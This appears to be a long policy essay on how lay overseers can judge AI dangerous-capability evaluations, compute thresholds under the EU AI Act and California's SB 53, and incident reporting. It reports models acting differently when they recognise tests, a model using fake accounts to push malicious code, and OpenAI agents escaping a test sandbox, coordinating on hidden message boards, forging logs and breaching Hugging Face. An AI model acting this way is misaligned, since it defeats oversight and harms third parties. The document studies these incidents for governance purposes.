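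A lay overseer can ask for the interval, look at its upper end, and consider whether a 2.6-fold increase would be acceptable. That is a value judgment, but a biologist would first have to explain how many people might attempt such a thing and how much of the work these tasks represent.

### Why should the score mean that the model is safe?

Even after a well-run test, the developer needs an argument that connects the result to safety. In spring 2025, the leading developers often gave a strong score and a reassuring conclusion with little reasoning to connect them. OpenAI reported four biology tests for o3. It noted that the model scored near the top of the scale on one, and on the other three the model matched or clearly beat human experts. One would expect roughly these scores from a dangerous model. OpenAI did not explain why it concluded otherwise, or what result would have changed its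 conclusion.

The other companies' cards had similar gaps. Google DeepMind judged that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not "consistently or completely" get a user through the hardest stages of making a weapon, but did not publish the score that would have counted as doing so. Anthropic published thresholds for many of its tests of Claude Sonnet 4 but did not explain what most of them meant or which ones its conclusion depended on. OpenAI ruled out dangerous cybersecurity ability, saying its models could not "sufficiently succeed" at professional-level hacking challenges. It never defined "sufficiently", and one of its systems had solved 70% of the challenges.

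The companies may have had good reasons that they did not disclose. But an expert cannot check an argument that the developer has not made, and noticing that it is missing takes no technical expertise.

By autumn 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had all acknowledged that their strongest models might give substantial help to someone making a biological weapon. Their case for releasing the models had come to depend on safeguards. Filters would block dangerous answers, and security measures would stop thieves from copying the models' weights and running them without the filters.

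When a model's dangerous ability is no longer in dispute, an overseer has to ask how well its safeguards hold up against someone determined to get past them. The UK's AI Security Institute measures this by timing how long its testers take to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules. That time rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, an increase of about 40 times, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The testers could still bypass the safeguards of every system they tried, but a developer could accurately report the improvement without mentioning this.

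Security claims are even harder for an outsider to judge. In 2025 xAI asserted that its measures would stop a motivated thief who did not work for a government, but it did not show why. Anthropic claimed strong protection against organised criminals, but shortly before it had to meet its own security standard, it had changed the standard to exclude insiders with access to the systems that hold the model weights. A careful reader could find this exclusion by comparing the two versions, but it would take a security engineer to judge how many employees it covered and whether an outside hacker could pass for one of them.

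Anthropic's card for Fable and Mythos 5.1 combines the two kinds of argument. The company judges that the model could help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, so the safeguards have to work. It also judges, "with some uncertainty", that the model could not replace the rare experts needed for a new kind of weapon and so has not crossed the next threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) presents the company's case on misalignment as eight numbered claims, some with sub-claims, followed by a list of limitations. A lay reader still cannot judge most of the claims but can see which ones the conclusion depends on and send each to the right specialist.

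### What developers leave out

A reader who has never seen a well-reported evaluation may not know what is missing from a poorly reported one. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) proposes a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, developed in consultation with 23 experts. Its 28 criteria, in six groups, cover the test's relevance to a real threat, its construction and marking, elicitation, the model's performance, the baseline, and the interpretation of the results. Anyone could check a system card against most of the criteria, such as whether it gives the number of questions and whether it states what result would rule the danger in or out. Meeting the standard shows only that a developer reported its test fully, and the test could still be bad.

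Reed and colleagues applied the standard to the reports for o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed of their time. For most tests, two of the three authors scored the report independently. All three then settled the disagreements and sent the results to the companies for comment. At most 23 criteria can apply to a single test, because some apply only when people mark the answers and others only when a model does.

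They found that 16 of the 23 criteria were met at least partly by at least one report, and eight of those fully. No single report met nearly that many. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one of its o3 tests, and 8 of 22 on another. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19. None of the three companies met the remaining seven criteria, which include giving a sample question, describing the elicitation in full, and stating what evidence would have overturned the conclusion.

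Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 on 33 private questions about biological weapons but gave no sample question, so a reader cannot tell whether the questions tested factual recall or planning. Companies have reasons to be cautious about publishing questions, because a published question could help an attacker or end up in a later model's training data. Reed and colleagues suggest blacking out the sensitive words, or showing the details to an independent body that can vouch for them.

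Their comparison has limits. It covers three reports from a few months of 2025, and the people who scored them had also helped write the standard. The authors also thought that reports were becoming more detailed over time. The comparison is still a useful model for a watchdog group because much of the work is patient checking, though the authors found that some criteria took judgment to apply.

Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, ask for information about the evaluators, which system cards also tend to omit. Their proposed "audit card" would record who did the evaluation, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, who chose and paid them, and whether anyone independent reviewed the work. It would also give the evaluators' assumptions, the reasons for their choices, and the limitations of the work.

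The authors scored 20 reports from 2023 to early 2025 on each of these points, from 0 for no information to 2 for a thorough account. The average score was 0.86. The reports did best on limitations (1.30) and on what the evaluators had tested (1.25), and worst on access and resources (0.35) and on selection and payment (0.15). As with STREAM, the scores measure disclosure, not quality, so a report could earn full marks by stating that nobody had reviewed it and explaining why.

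An overseer with no technical training can use nearly everything on an audit card to judge specialists by their record and interests, which Collins and Evans call discrimination. If the card shows that the evaluator had two days with the model and that the developer paid for the work, the overseer has good reason to look harder. They would have to ask someone who runs such tests whether two days were enough.

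### When the model may know it is a test

Everything so far assumes that a model behaves in a test as it would in use. This assumption has become less safe as models have got better at recognising tests, an ability known as evaluation awareness or test awareness. AISI describes its recent findings in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), in 96% of runs of one test before the release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered whether it was being evaluated.

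The figure is easy to misread because a model can consider a possibility without believing it, and neither considering nor believing it shows that the model behaved differently as a result. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* says Anthropic reported about 29% of transcripts for the earlier Mythos Preview. That number came from a different test, so the two figures don't show a trend.

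Some invented figures show why it matters whether a model can tell that it is being tested. Suppose a model would cheat on 30% of real tasks. If it cannot tell tests from real work, the probability that it gets through 20 tests without cheating is 0.7²⁰, or less than one in a thousand, so a clean record would be strong evidence that the model does not cheat this often. Now suppose it recognises nine tests out of ten and behaves well in those. It will cheat in only 3% of tests, and the probability of a clean record rises to 0.97²⁰, or about 54%. A perfectly honest model would also have a clean record, so the 20 tests now do very little to distinguish the two. Running more of the same tests would help somewhat, but if the model recognised all of them, no number would be enough.

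There is still little evidence on how much awareness changes behaviour in practice. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a small experiment with a task designed to tempt models into cheating. Telling Claude Fable 5.2 in one added line that the task was part of a benchmark cut its cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work "very tentative", and this comparison used only one task.

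*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines a larger measurement that Anthropic has published. Anthropic's tools found internal signs that the model was treating the situation as a test, and that this had shaped a real choice, in 43% of the transcripts from its automated audit of Mythos 5.2 and 36% of those for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that the system card gives almost no estimate of the direction in which those choices shifted, or by how much. Without that estimate, readers can't tell how much less to trust the audit.

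A model that thinks it is in a test may also behave worse, so the direction of the effect is not obvious. In an AISI test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure the developer who maintained it. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed the situation in simulations and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were not real. The model also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

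Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence even if the model thought nobody would get hurt. Their results support this, since the model had bad reasons for thinking so and might reason the same way outside a test. Good behaviour can be harder to interpret. Newer Claude models did better in the replayed scenario, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the cause was better training or test awareness, as XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports.

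When two expert teams disagree about the same behaviour, a legislator is unlikely to settle the question by reading more closely. They can still ask what happened when the testers varied the model's belief that it was being tested, which is the experiment most likely to help. They can also look for admissions of doubt. For example, Anthropic's Risk Report lists among its limitations the possibility that test awareness is more common than Anthropic believes.

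### Wordings that call for a question

Four common ways of presenting a true result deserve particular suspicion. For each, an overseer can ask a question that requires no technical training.

The most familiar kind of result is an average score, which can hide how inconsistent a model is. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of the same question. The researchers built the questions from ones that some model had already got wrong, so these figures do not describe everyday use. An average can also hide a rare success at a dangerous task. A model that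 usually fails to design a working attack may succeed once in ten tries, and an attacker may need only one success. The overseer should therefore ask how many tries it took to get the worst result, and what that result was, whether a safeguard failing or a model succeeding at something dangerous.

An evaluation result can also mislead if it comes only from tests with the safeguards on. The model may score badly because it refuses to answer rather than because it lacks the knowledge, and the score won't show what could happen if a user got around the safeguards. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, argue that developers should report tests from both before and after they add safeguards. They illustrated this with four models current at the time. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both scored 70–75% on questions about hazardous chemistry, but when the researchers reworded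 the questions as openly dangerous requests, GPT-4o complied with half of them and o1 with fewer than 15%. Both figures were needed to show that GPT-4o was the most worrying of the four. The researchers had no access to versions without safeguards, so they had to test knowledge with questions harmless enough not to trigger the safeguards. Developers do have such versions, so the question to ask them is what the model could do with the safeguards off.

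A poorly chosen baseline can make almost any result look modest. In 2025 Anthropic repeatedly pointed out that Claude Sonnet 4 was less capable than Claude Opus 4. But Anthropic had already said that Opus 4 might be dangerous, and a less capable model could be dangerous too. McCaslin and colleagues warn about the phrase "above human average", which developers have used without making clear how expert the humans were. An overseer can ask whom or what the model was compared with, and why that comparison is the right one. A good answer would name the people or models, describe their resources, and explain their relevance to the threat. For a claim about novices, the right comparison is novices with a search engine, as in the trial by Hong and colleagues.

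A report of "no evidence" can follow a thorough search or no search at all. When Meta released Llama 3.1, a model whose weights anyone could download, it said it had "not detected a meaningful uplift in malicious actor abilities". Bowen and colleagues call this vague, since Meta offered little else about its tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. In September 2026, Anthropic similarly wrote that it had "not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak" for Fable 5.1. That statement might be well founded, but its strength depends on how many people attacked the safeguards, how skilled they were and how long they spent. Interpreting such statements requires asking how likely the tests were to find the problem if it existed. Even a careful study can be too small to detect a large effect reliably. If AI had doubled the novices' success rate in the trial by Hong and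 colleagues, a study of that size would more likely than not have missed it.

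## How much engineering does a compute threshold require?

Someone has to decide whether the law covers a model before anyone can ask whether its developer tested it properly. The EU and California both decide this mainly by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication. This looks like the easiest judgment in AI oversight because it only requires comparing two numbers.

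Lawmakers had good reasons beyond convenience for choosing a compute threshold. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, notes that models trained with more compute have generally been more capable. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, but can test for dangerous abilities only once there is a model. The company that rents out the chips could also check the amount of compute without learning how the model works. And because compute is expensive, a high threshold mostly exempts small companies.

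### What the two thresholds trigger

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is among the most advanced and so poses systemic risk. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the developer should estimate training compute before the main training run and explain its method. The developer must also meet the Act's duties on systemic risk. It can argue that its model is an exception, but it bears the burden of proof, and the duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or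 €15 million.

California's threshold is ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations. Under SB 53, a company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training a model that it intends to take past that number. It must then publish a short transparency report with each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents, even if its revenue is below the $500 million that triggers heavier duties. Legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million during the bill's passage, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). Applying the compute threshold may require an engineer, unlike the revenue threshold, which an accountant can check.

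### Six times parameters times tokens

The standard shortcut for estimating training compute is

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is the compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters (the model's weights) and D is the number of tokens, the words and word fragments that the model reads in training. The 6 comes from counting operations. To process a token, the model does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many operations again, which makes six in all.

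Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is above the EU's threshold and below California's. The Commission accepts estimates accurate to within 30%. An error of that size would not change either result here, but it could matter for a developer that reported 8 × 10²⁴, because the true figure might be as high as 1.04 × 10²⁵, which is above the EU's threshold.

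Suppose a model is trained on the same 15 trillion tokens but has 1 trillion parameters and uses only 50 billion of them on any one token. Engineers call this design a mixture of experts, because the model contains many sub-networks and sends each token through just a few.

| Model | Parameters counted | Training compute | EU threshold (10²⁵) | California threshold (10²⁶) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 billion parameters, all active | 400 billion | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | Above | Below |
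| 1 trillion parameters, 50 billion active | 50 billion (correct) | 4.5 × 10²⁴ | Below | Below |
| 1 trillion parameters, 50 billion active | 1 trillion (wrong) | 9 × 10²⁵ | Above | Below |

The correct count is 50 billion, because the model does no arithmetic with the parameters it skips. A lawyer who correctly compared 9 × 10²⁵ with 10²⁵ would still wrongly conclude that the model exceeds the threshold. This mistake is easy to make because the Commission defines P as the "total number of model parameters". The only warning is that the formula is for "some dense" language models. "Dense" means that the model uses all its parameters on every token, so the formula as written does not cover a mixture of experts. A careful reader will see the word but may not know that it changes the answer by a factor of twenty.

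The same passage contains what looks like a mistake that only a specialist would catch. The formula leaves out the work of relating each token to the others in the input, which grows with the input's length. A footnote is meant to limit the formula to models where this work is negligible, by requiring the number of parameters to be much larger than a twelfth of the input length. Any modern language model passes that test. In the 2020 paper that the Commission cites for the formula, Jared Kaplan and his co-authors instead compare the input length with the model's width, the length of the list of numbers that represents each token. Using parameters instead of width matters for a small model that trains on very long inputs. A model 2,000 numbers wide that read 100,000 tokens at a time would do more of the omitted work than of the work the formula counts, yet it would pass the footnote's test.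 Developers usually do most of their training on much shorter inputs, so the apparent mistake probably affects few real estimates.

Developers can also estimate compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their maximum speed and the share of that speed they achieved. This avoids the question of active parameters. Erben and colleagues want developers to report both estimates, because a large gap between them would suggest that one is wrong. A reader with no technical training could spot the gap, but explaining it would probably require an engineer.

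### What goes into the total

Whichever method a developer uses, it has to decide which compute to count. SB 53 counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. The European Commission counts more. In principle, it includes all compute that contributes to the model's abilities, with exceptions such as safety testing and research that only adds to the staff's knowledge.

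Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specialised set of data. When the original developer does it, the compute counts toward the model's total. Another company that fine-tunes the model becomes responsible as a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. For the 400-billion-parameter model above, a third is 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Few companies will come close, since fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the main run's compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). The rule is easy to apply, but it doesn't measure how much the model changed. Erben and colleagues note that modest amounts of later training can substantially improve particular abilities.

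In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many tasks and learns from the attempts that score well. The simple formula can miss much of this compute if D includes only the text in the original data set and not the attempts. Scoring the attempts also uses compute. The Commission excludes the compute used to train a separate scoring model but does not specifically say whether to count the compute used to run it. *Thomson* (2026) reports that the developer of the Thomson language models set aside 32 chips for scoring throughout each reinforcement-learning stage and counted them. Another developer might read the same rules and leave such chips out.

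Synthetic data, text that a model writes for use in training, can determine whether a model crosses the threshold. Suppose the developer of the trillion-parameter model used a model of the same design to write 60 trillion tokens, kept the best 6 trillion and included them in its 15 trillion training tokens. Writing a token takes about two operations per active parameter, so the 60 trillion tokens took 2 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × (6 × 10¹³) = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Under the Commission's rules, the developer must count the discarded text too, which brings the total for generation and training to 1.05 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just above the EU's threshold. A developer that counted only the text it kept would report 5.1 × 10²⁴. If it made the synthetic data public, it might not have to count any of the compute used to generate it, because the Commission excludes data that anyone can get. The Commission also excludes failed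 experiments in generating data, so someone who can interpret the developer's records has to judge whether a discarded batch was part of a successful process or a failed experiment.

Distillation means training a model, usually a smaller one, on the output of a stronger one. The guidelines exclude the compute used to train the stronger model, though they seem to count the compute used to generate its output, as synthetic data. But Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a law firm's commentary, appears to interpret the guidelines as counting the original model's compute when deciding whether a distilled version is a general-purpose model. That interpretation may rest on another passage, in which the Commission treats everything a developer does after the main training run as part of the same model's lifecycle.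 How the two passages fit together is a legal question that doesn't require an engineer.

The exclusion also gives developers a reason to train a new model on an old model's outputs rather than start from its weights, because they have to add the old model's compute only if they reuse the weights. Erben and colleagues warn that every definition of this kind encourages designs that comply with the letter of the rule but avoid its purpose.

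### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

An accurate number can mislead people who don't know what it covers. In December 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a technical report that put the cost of training its V3 model at $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million hours of chip time at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The next month, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3 that competed with OpenAI's best public models, and many people repeated the figure as the price of building a leading AI system.

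DeepSeek stated in the report that the figure covered only the official training of V3, and not earlier research or experiments. It also didn't cover the reinforcement learning that turned V3 into R1, or the cost of buying the chips and paying the staff. The figure therefore wasn't comparable to an American company's annual research budget, which covers much more than one training run. A reader with no technical training could have found the exclusions in the report.

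It takes more knowledge to check that the chip hours are plausible. V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active on each token, and it read 14.8 trillion tokens. Counting the active parameters gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and counting all of them gives about 6 × 10²⁵. The Commission uses a maximum speed of 989 trillion operations a second for Nvidia's H100 chip, and DeepSeek's H800 chips have the same maximum for this kind of work. At that speed, 2.788 million hours would allow about 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations. The smaller estimate therefore needs the chips to run at a third of their maximum, which is believable. The larger one needs six times the maximum, which is impossible. (DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic at lower precision, which can double the maximum, but not multiply it by six.)

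This check supports DeepSeek's account of the final run, but not the conclusion that anyone with $6 million could have built V3, because it doesn't measure how many experiments came before. The Commission also deliberately excludes exploratory research from the compute it counts toward a threshold, so even a correct official total can be a poor guide to what a model took to develop.

### When outsiders cannot count

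DeepSeek published enough for outsiders to check its arithmetic, but developers often don't publish that much. The OpenAI model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was an internal model that the company did not intend to release. LawAI, a legal research institute, notes in its *Recommended Amendments to California’s AI Incident Reporting Provisions* that public information does not show whether the model's training compute exceeded 10²⁶ operations. SB 53 requires incident reports only for models above that threshold and encourages them for others, so the public can't tell whether the model met a basic condition for mandatory reporting.

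An engineer outside OpenAI could try to estimate the model's compute from its benchmark scores, which Erben and colleagues suggest using to find models that may have crossed the threshold unreported. But a company can keep an internal model's scores private, and this method would overestimate the compute used by an unusually efficient model. An official who can legally demand training records would learn more than an expert without them. Erben and colleagues also suggest asking cloud companies for their usage data, though they think this may require new law or the companies' cooperation.

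LawAI proposes to attach the reporting duty to the developer instead of the model. A company that qualified as a frontier developer would have to report serious incidents involving any of its general-purpose models, including internal ones and those still in training. Officials would still need to establish that the company had trained, or set out to train, at least one model with more than 10²⁶ operations, but they wouldn't have to count compute again after every incident. The main drawback would be more reports, some of them about models that could do little harm.

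This could conflict with advice from the experts whose work shaped SB 53. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), from a working group convened by the governor, concludes that generic thresholds based on the developer "seem to be generally undesirable". The objection applies more strongly to rules based only on company size. A large retailer may never train a dangerous model, and a well-funded laboratory with no revenue would avoid SB 53's heavier duties. LawAI's version avoids the retailer problem because it covers only companies already training at the frontier.

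### Where the threshold belongs and what it tracks

Checking whether a model exceeds a compute threshold is a question of measurement, but setting the threshold is a policy choice that depends partly on how many models the regulator can examine. Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU's threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ because they want it to cover only the 10 to 20 most advanced models and think 10²⁵ catches too many. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) listed the lower figure as still in force in September 2026. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10²⁵ and 81 above 10²⁶ by the end of 2028. If that is right, even the higher threshold will cover far more than 20 models by then.

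Developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less compute, so a regulator that wants to cover every model with a certain dangerous ability would have to lower the compute threshold over time. Engineers can forecast how many models each threshold would catch, but they have no special authority to decide whether it is worse to miss a dangerous model or to burden a harmless one. In the EU, the Commission can change the threshold itself. California's legislators left the decision with the Legislature, removing a provision that would have let the Attorney General adjust who the law covers. The Department of Technology's first yearly recommendations are due by 1 January 2027.

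Whether compute still tracks danger is a research question, and the evidence is mixed. Erben and colleagues report that compute helps predict a model's average performance across many tasks but is unreliable for any single task. That is a serious weakness, because a regulator often cares about one ability, such as helping to make a weapon. LawAI expects models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations to overtake the current frontier in the near future. V3's training compute was about a third of the EU's threshold.

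A further problem is that neither threshold counts the compute used to run a model. A model can do better if it reasons for longer or makes many attempts and picks the best. Ansari suggests that, with this extra compute, a model trained with only 10²⁴ FLOP might have an ability that would otherwise take 10²⁶ FLOP of training. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, thinks this threatens the whole threshold approach, though he notes that the gains can level off unless researchers find ways to make use of the extra compute. He thinks adding this compute to the total would not work well, because the total would then depend on how someone used the model. The same model could be below the threshold for one customer and above it for another, and the developer could not know the total in advance.

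These weaknesses matter less if crossing the threshold only prompts a closer look. Heim and Koessler (2024), in an earlier paper also called *Training Compute Thresholds*, defend compute as one tool among many and think regulators should also test models' abilities. The European Commission can already designate a model below the 10²⁵ threshold as a systemic risk because of its capabilities or impact. Another study for the Commission's research service, in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, proposes identifying the most capable models by combining their scores on varied benchmarks. That would measure ability more directly than compute does, but officials would need someone who could tell whether the testers had brought out each model's full ability.

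## Which parts of incident triage need an engineer?

Some of the models that a law covers will do harm or escape their developer's control. Incident triage means sorting these events by type, severity and urgency to find the ones that need a response. Its five steps call for different kinds of knowledge.

| Step | What it takes |
|---|---|
| Noticing the event | Security engineers and monitoring tools, then people who pass the news on |
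| Deciding whether to report it | Mostly legal reading, unless the legal test depends on a technical estimate |
| Rating its severity | An engineer to explain what could have happened, and a value choice about how much that matters |
| Finding the cause | Experiments by machine-learning specialists who have the model and its records |
| Choosing a response | Engineering for the repair, and law, policy or management for most of the rest |

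OpenAI and several governments had to work through all five after the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026.

### What happened at Hugging Face

OpenAI meant its agents (copies of a model that carry out long tasks with software tools) to work alone and offline in many of its training runs and tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the first sign of trouble came on 12 May, when an agent left a note on a shared internal service asking other agents for a missing file. Two weeks later, an agent reached the internet. An internal team noticed both kinds of behaviour in late May. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to agents using the shared service as a message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop.

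On 4 July the agents' heavy activity crashed the service. The security team rebuilt it, which happened to erase the message board, and testing resumed. By 8 July the agents had a new message board and were back on the internet.

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and use security flaws. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to see what the models could do. An internal research model caused most of the trouble, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on 9 July, also took part. Agents that were stuck on the test looked for its answers on other companies' systems, and between 10 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Axios reports that they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took complete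 control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into OpenAI's own systems and read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. A few agents saw what the others were doing and declined to join.

When Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, it had already reported it to law enforcement but did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) recounts that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a worried customer, asking whether the attack had affected its data. OpenAI did not discover that the attackers were its own agents until 20 July, after an alert about strange activity in its own systems. It then told Hugging Face and, on 21 July, the public.

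### Who noticed

Detecting this incident required technical skill and access to the systems. Hugging Face's staff found the intrusion and shut it down themselves. OpenAI's engineers saw parts of the problem in late May, on 27 June and in early July, but did not connect them. OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders who handled the July crash did not know about the message board or understand its significance, although colleagues had seen agents using it weeks earlier.

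So OpenAI had the expertise, but the information did not reach the people who needed it. An overseer can investigate that failure by asking who knew what on each date, whom they told, and who had the authority to stop the test. This doesn't require understanding how the agents got out.

OpenAI's claim about what better monitoring would have done is harder to assess. The company often monitors a model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before it answers or acts, but did not do so in these tests. It says its "currently deployed" system would have caught the relevant activity and alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But "currently" meant late August, and OpenAI had spent the weeks since the incident improving its monitoring with the benefit of hindsight. A careful reader can notice that word and ask how the July version would have performed.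 An engineer would also want to know how many false alarms the newer version raises.

People outside the companies mostly learn of incidents by reading about them, and software can do some of that reading. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an automated monitor that writes entries from news stories and classifies the events. It wrote at least three entries on this incident. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) records that nobody stole customer data. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026) adds four more platforms and the theft of unspecified data. OECD's *OpenAI's Codex Persistent Mode Causes Security Incident at Hugging Face* (2026) attributes the incident to trials of a new feature in OpenAI's coding tool, which does not match OpenAI's account. The OECD labels the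 text as AI-generated and not its official view. Anyone counting entries would count this incident at least three times. A clerk could merge the entries by comparing names and dates, but would need the companies' records to decide which version was right.

### Why California did not require a report

SB 53 normally gives a frontier developer 15 days from discovery to report a critical safety incident to the state. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The California Legislature defined four categories:

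1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm. (The bar is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.)
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deception against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour.

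At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said the incident "did not meet the threshold". A spokesperson later told Mission Local that the law was never meant to cover every security breach connected to an AI company.

Anyone who knew the basic facts could reach the same conclusion about the first three categories. Nobody was hurt, and there is no sign of damage close to a billion dollars.

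The fourth category is less clear, even setting aside whether the main model had used enough training compute for the law to cover it. Some agents forged parts of their own activity logs, which looks like deception against the developer. The law's exclusion for evaluations covers only those designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning deception that subverts the developer's controls. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But a lawyer could argue that the exclusion does not apply, because OpenAI was using ExploitGym to test whether its agents could hack into software, not whether they would deceive OpenAI.

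To apply the law's phrase "materially increased catastrophic risk" rigorously, someone would have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe before and after the incident, then decide whether the difference was material. No engineer has a reliable method for this. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and writes that its models now present "the possibility of loss-of-control incidents". An official could reasonably quote those words to a company that denied any increase in risk. The company could answer that the incident merely revealed a risk that was already there, and the wording of the law doesn't settle who would be right.

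An official who wanted to go further would have had little information to work with, even if the office had hired an engineer. The law requires a developer to provide only a short description of an incident, makes follow-up reports optional, and does not authorize the office to demand a technical investigation.

### Why OpenAI reported it in Europe

OpenAI reported the incident to the EU's AI Office. The explanation in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), is almost entirely legal.

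The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Only harm to property could plausibly apply to Hugging Face. But lawyers appear to read "property" here as physical objects, and the agents damaged none. So on a literal reading, OpenAI had no duty to report in Europe either.

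According to LawAI, the problem arose because legislators wrote the definition for AI systems with a specific purpose, then added rules for general-purpose models without adapting it. In its guidelines, the European Commission has tried to fill the gap by treating "serious cybersecurity breaches" related to a model as serious incidents. The Code of Practice requires signatories, including OpenAI, to report such a breach if their model was directly or indirectly involved. Neither document binds a court, but the Commission alone enforces these rules and has said it will follow its own interpretation.

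Whether the incident was reportable also depended on which models were involved, because the Act's duties apply to models on the EU market. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that the model mainly responsible was never on that market. LawAI answers that GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved and went on sale on 9 July, before the agents got into Hugging Face. Sol's involvement made the incident reportable, and OpenAI then had to include the other model because a report without it would have left out most of what happened.

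The argument needs one fact from the engineers: whether Sol took part. The remaining difficulty is using words precisely. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, which announces that 15 states want answers from the company, states that in July OpenAI "released an experimental artificial intelligence model". If this refers to the internal model, it contradicts OpenAI's account, and a reader can notice that without an engineer's help. Whether the model was released could decide whether EU law imposes a duty to report.

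OpenAI has been less forthcoming about other incidents. In May its agents flooded a public code library for the Ruby programming language with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. According to LawAI, OpenAI did not report this to the AI Office. OpenAI did eventually report that its agents had taken over a dormant German wiki in the spring and used it to message each other. A Commission spokesperson would not disclose when the report arrived, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The date matters because the Act requires reports "without undue delay".

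### Would observable events make better triggers?

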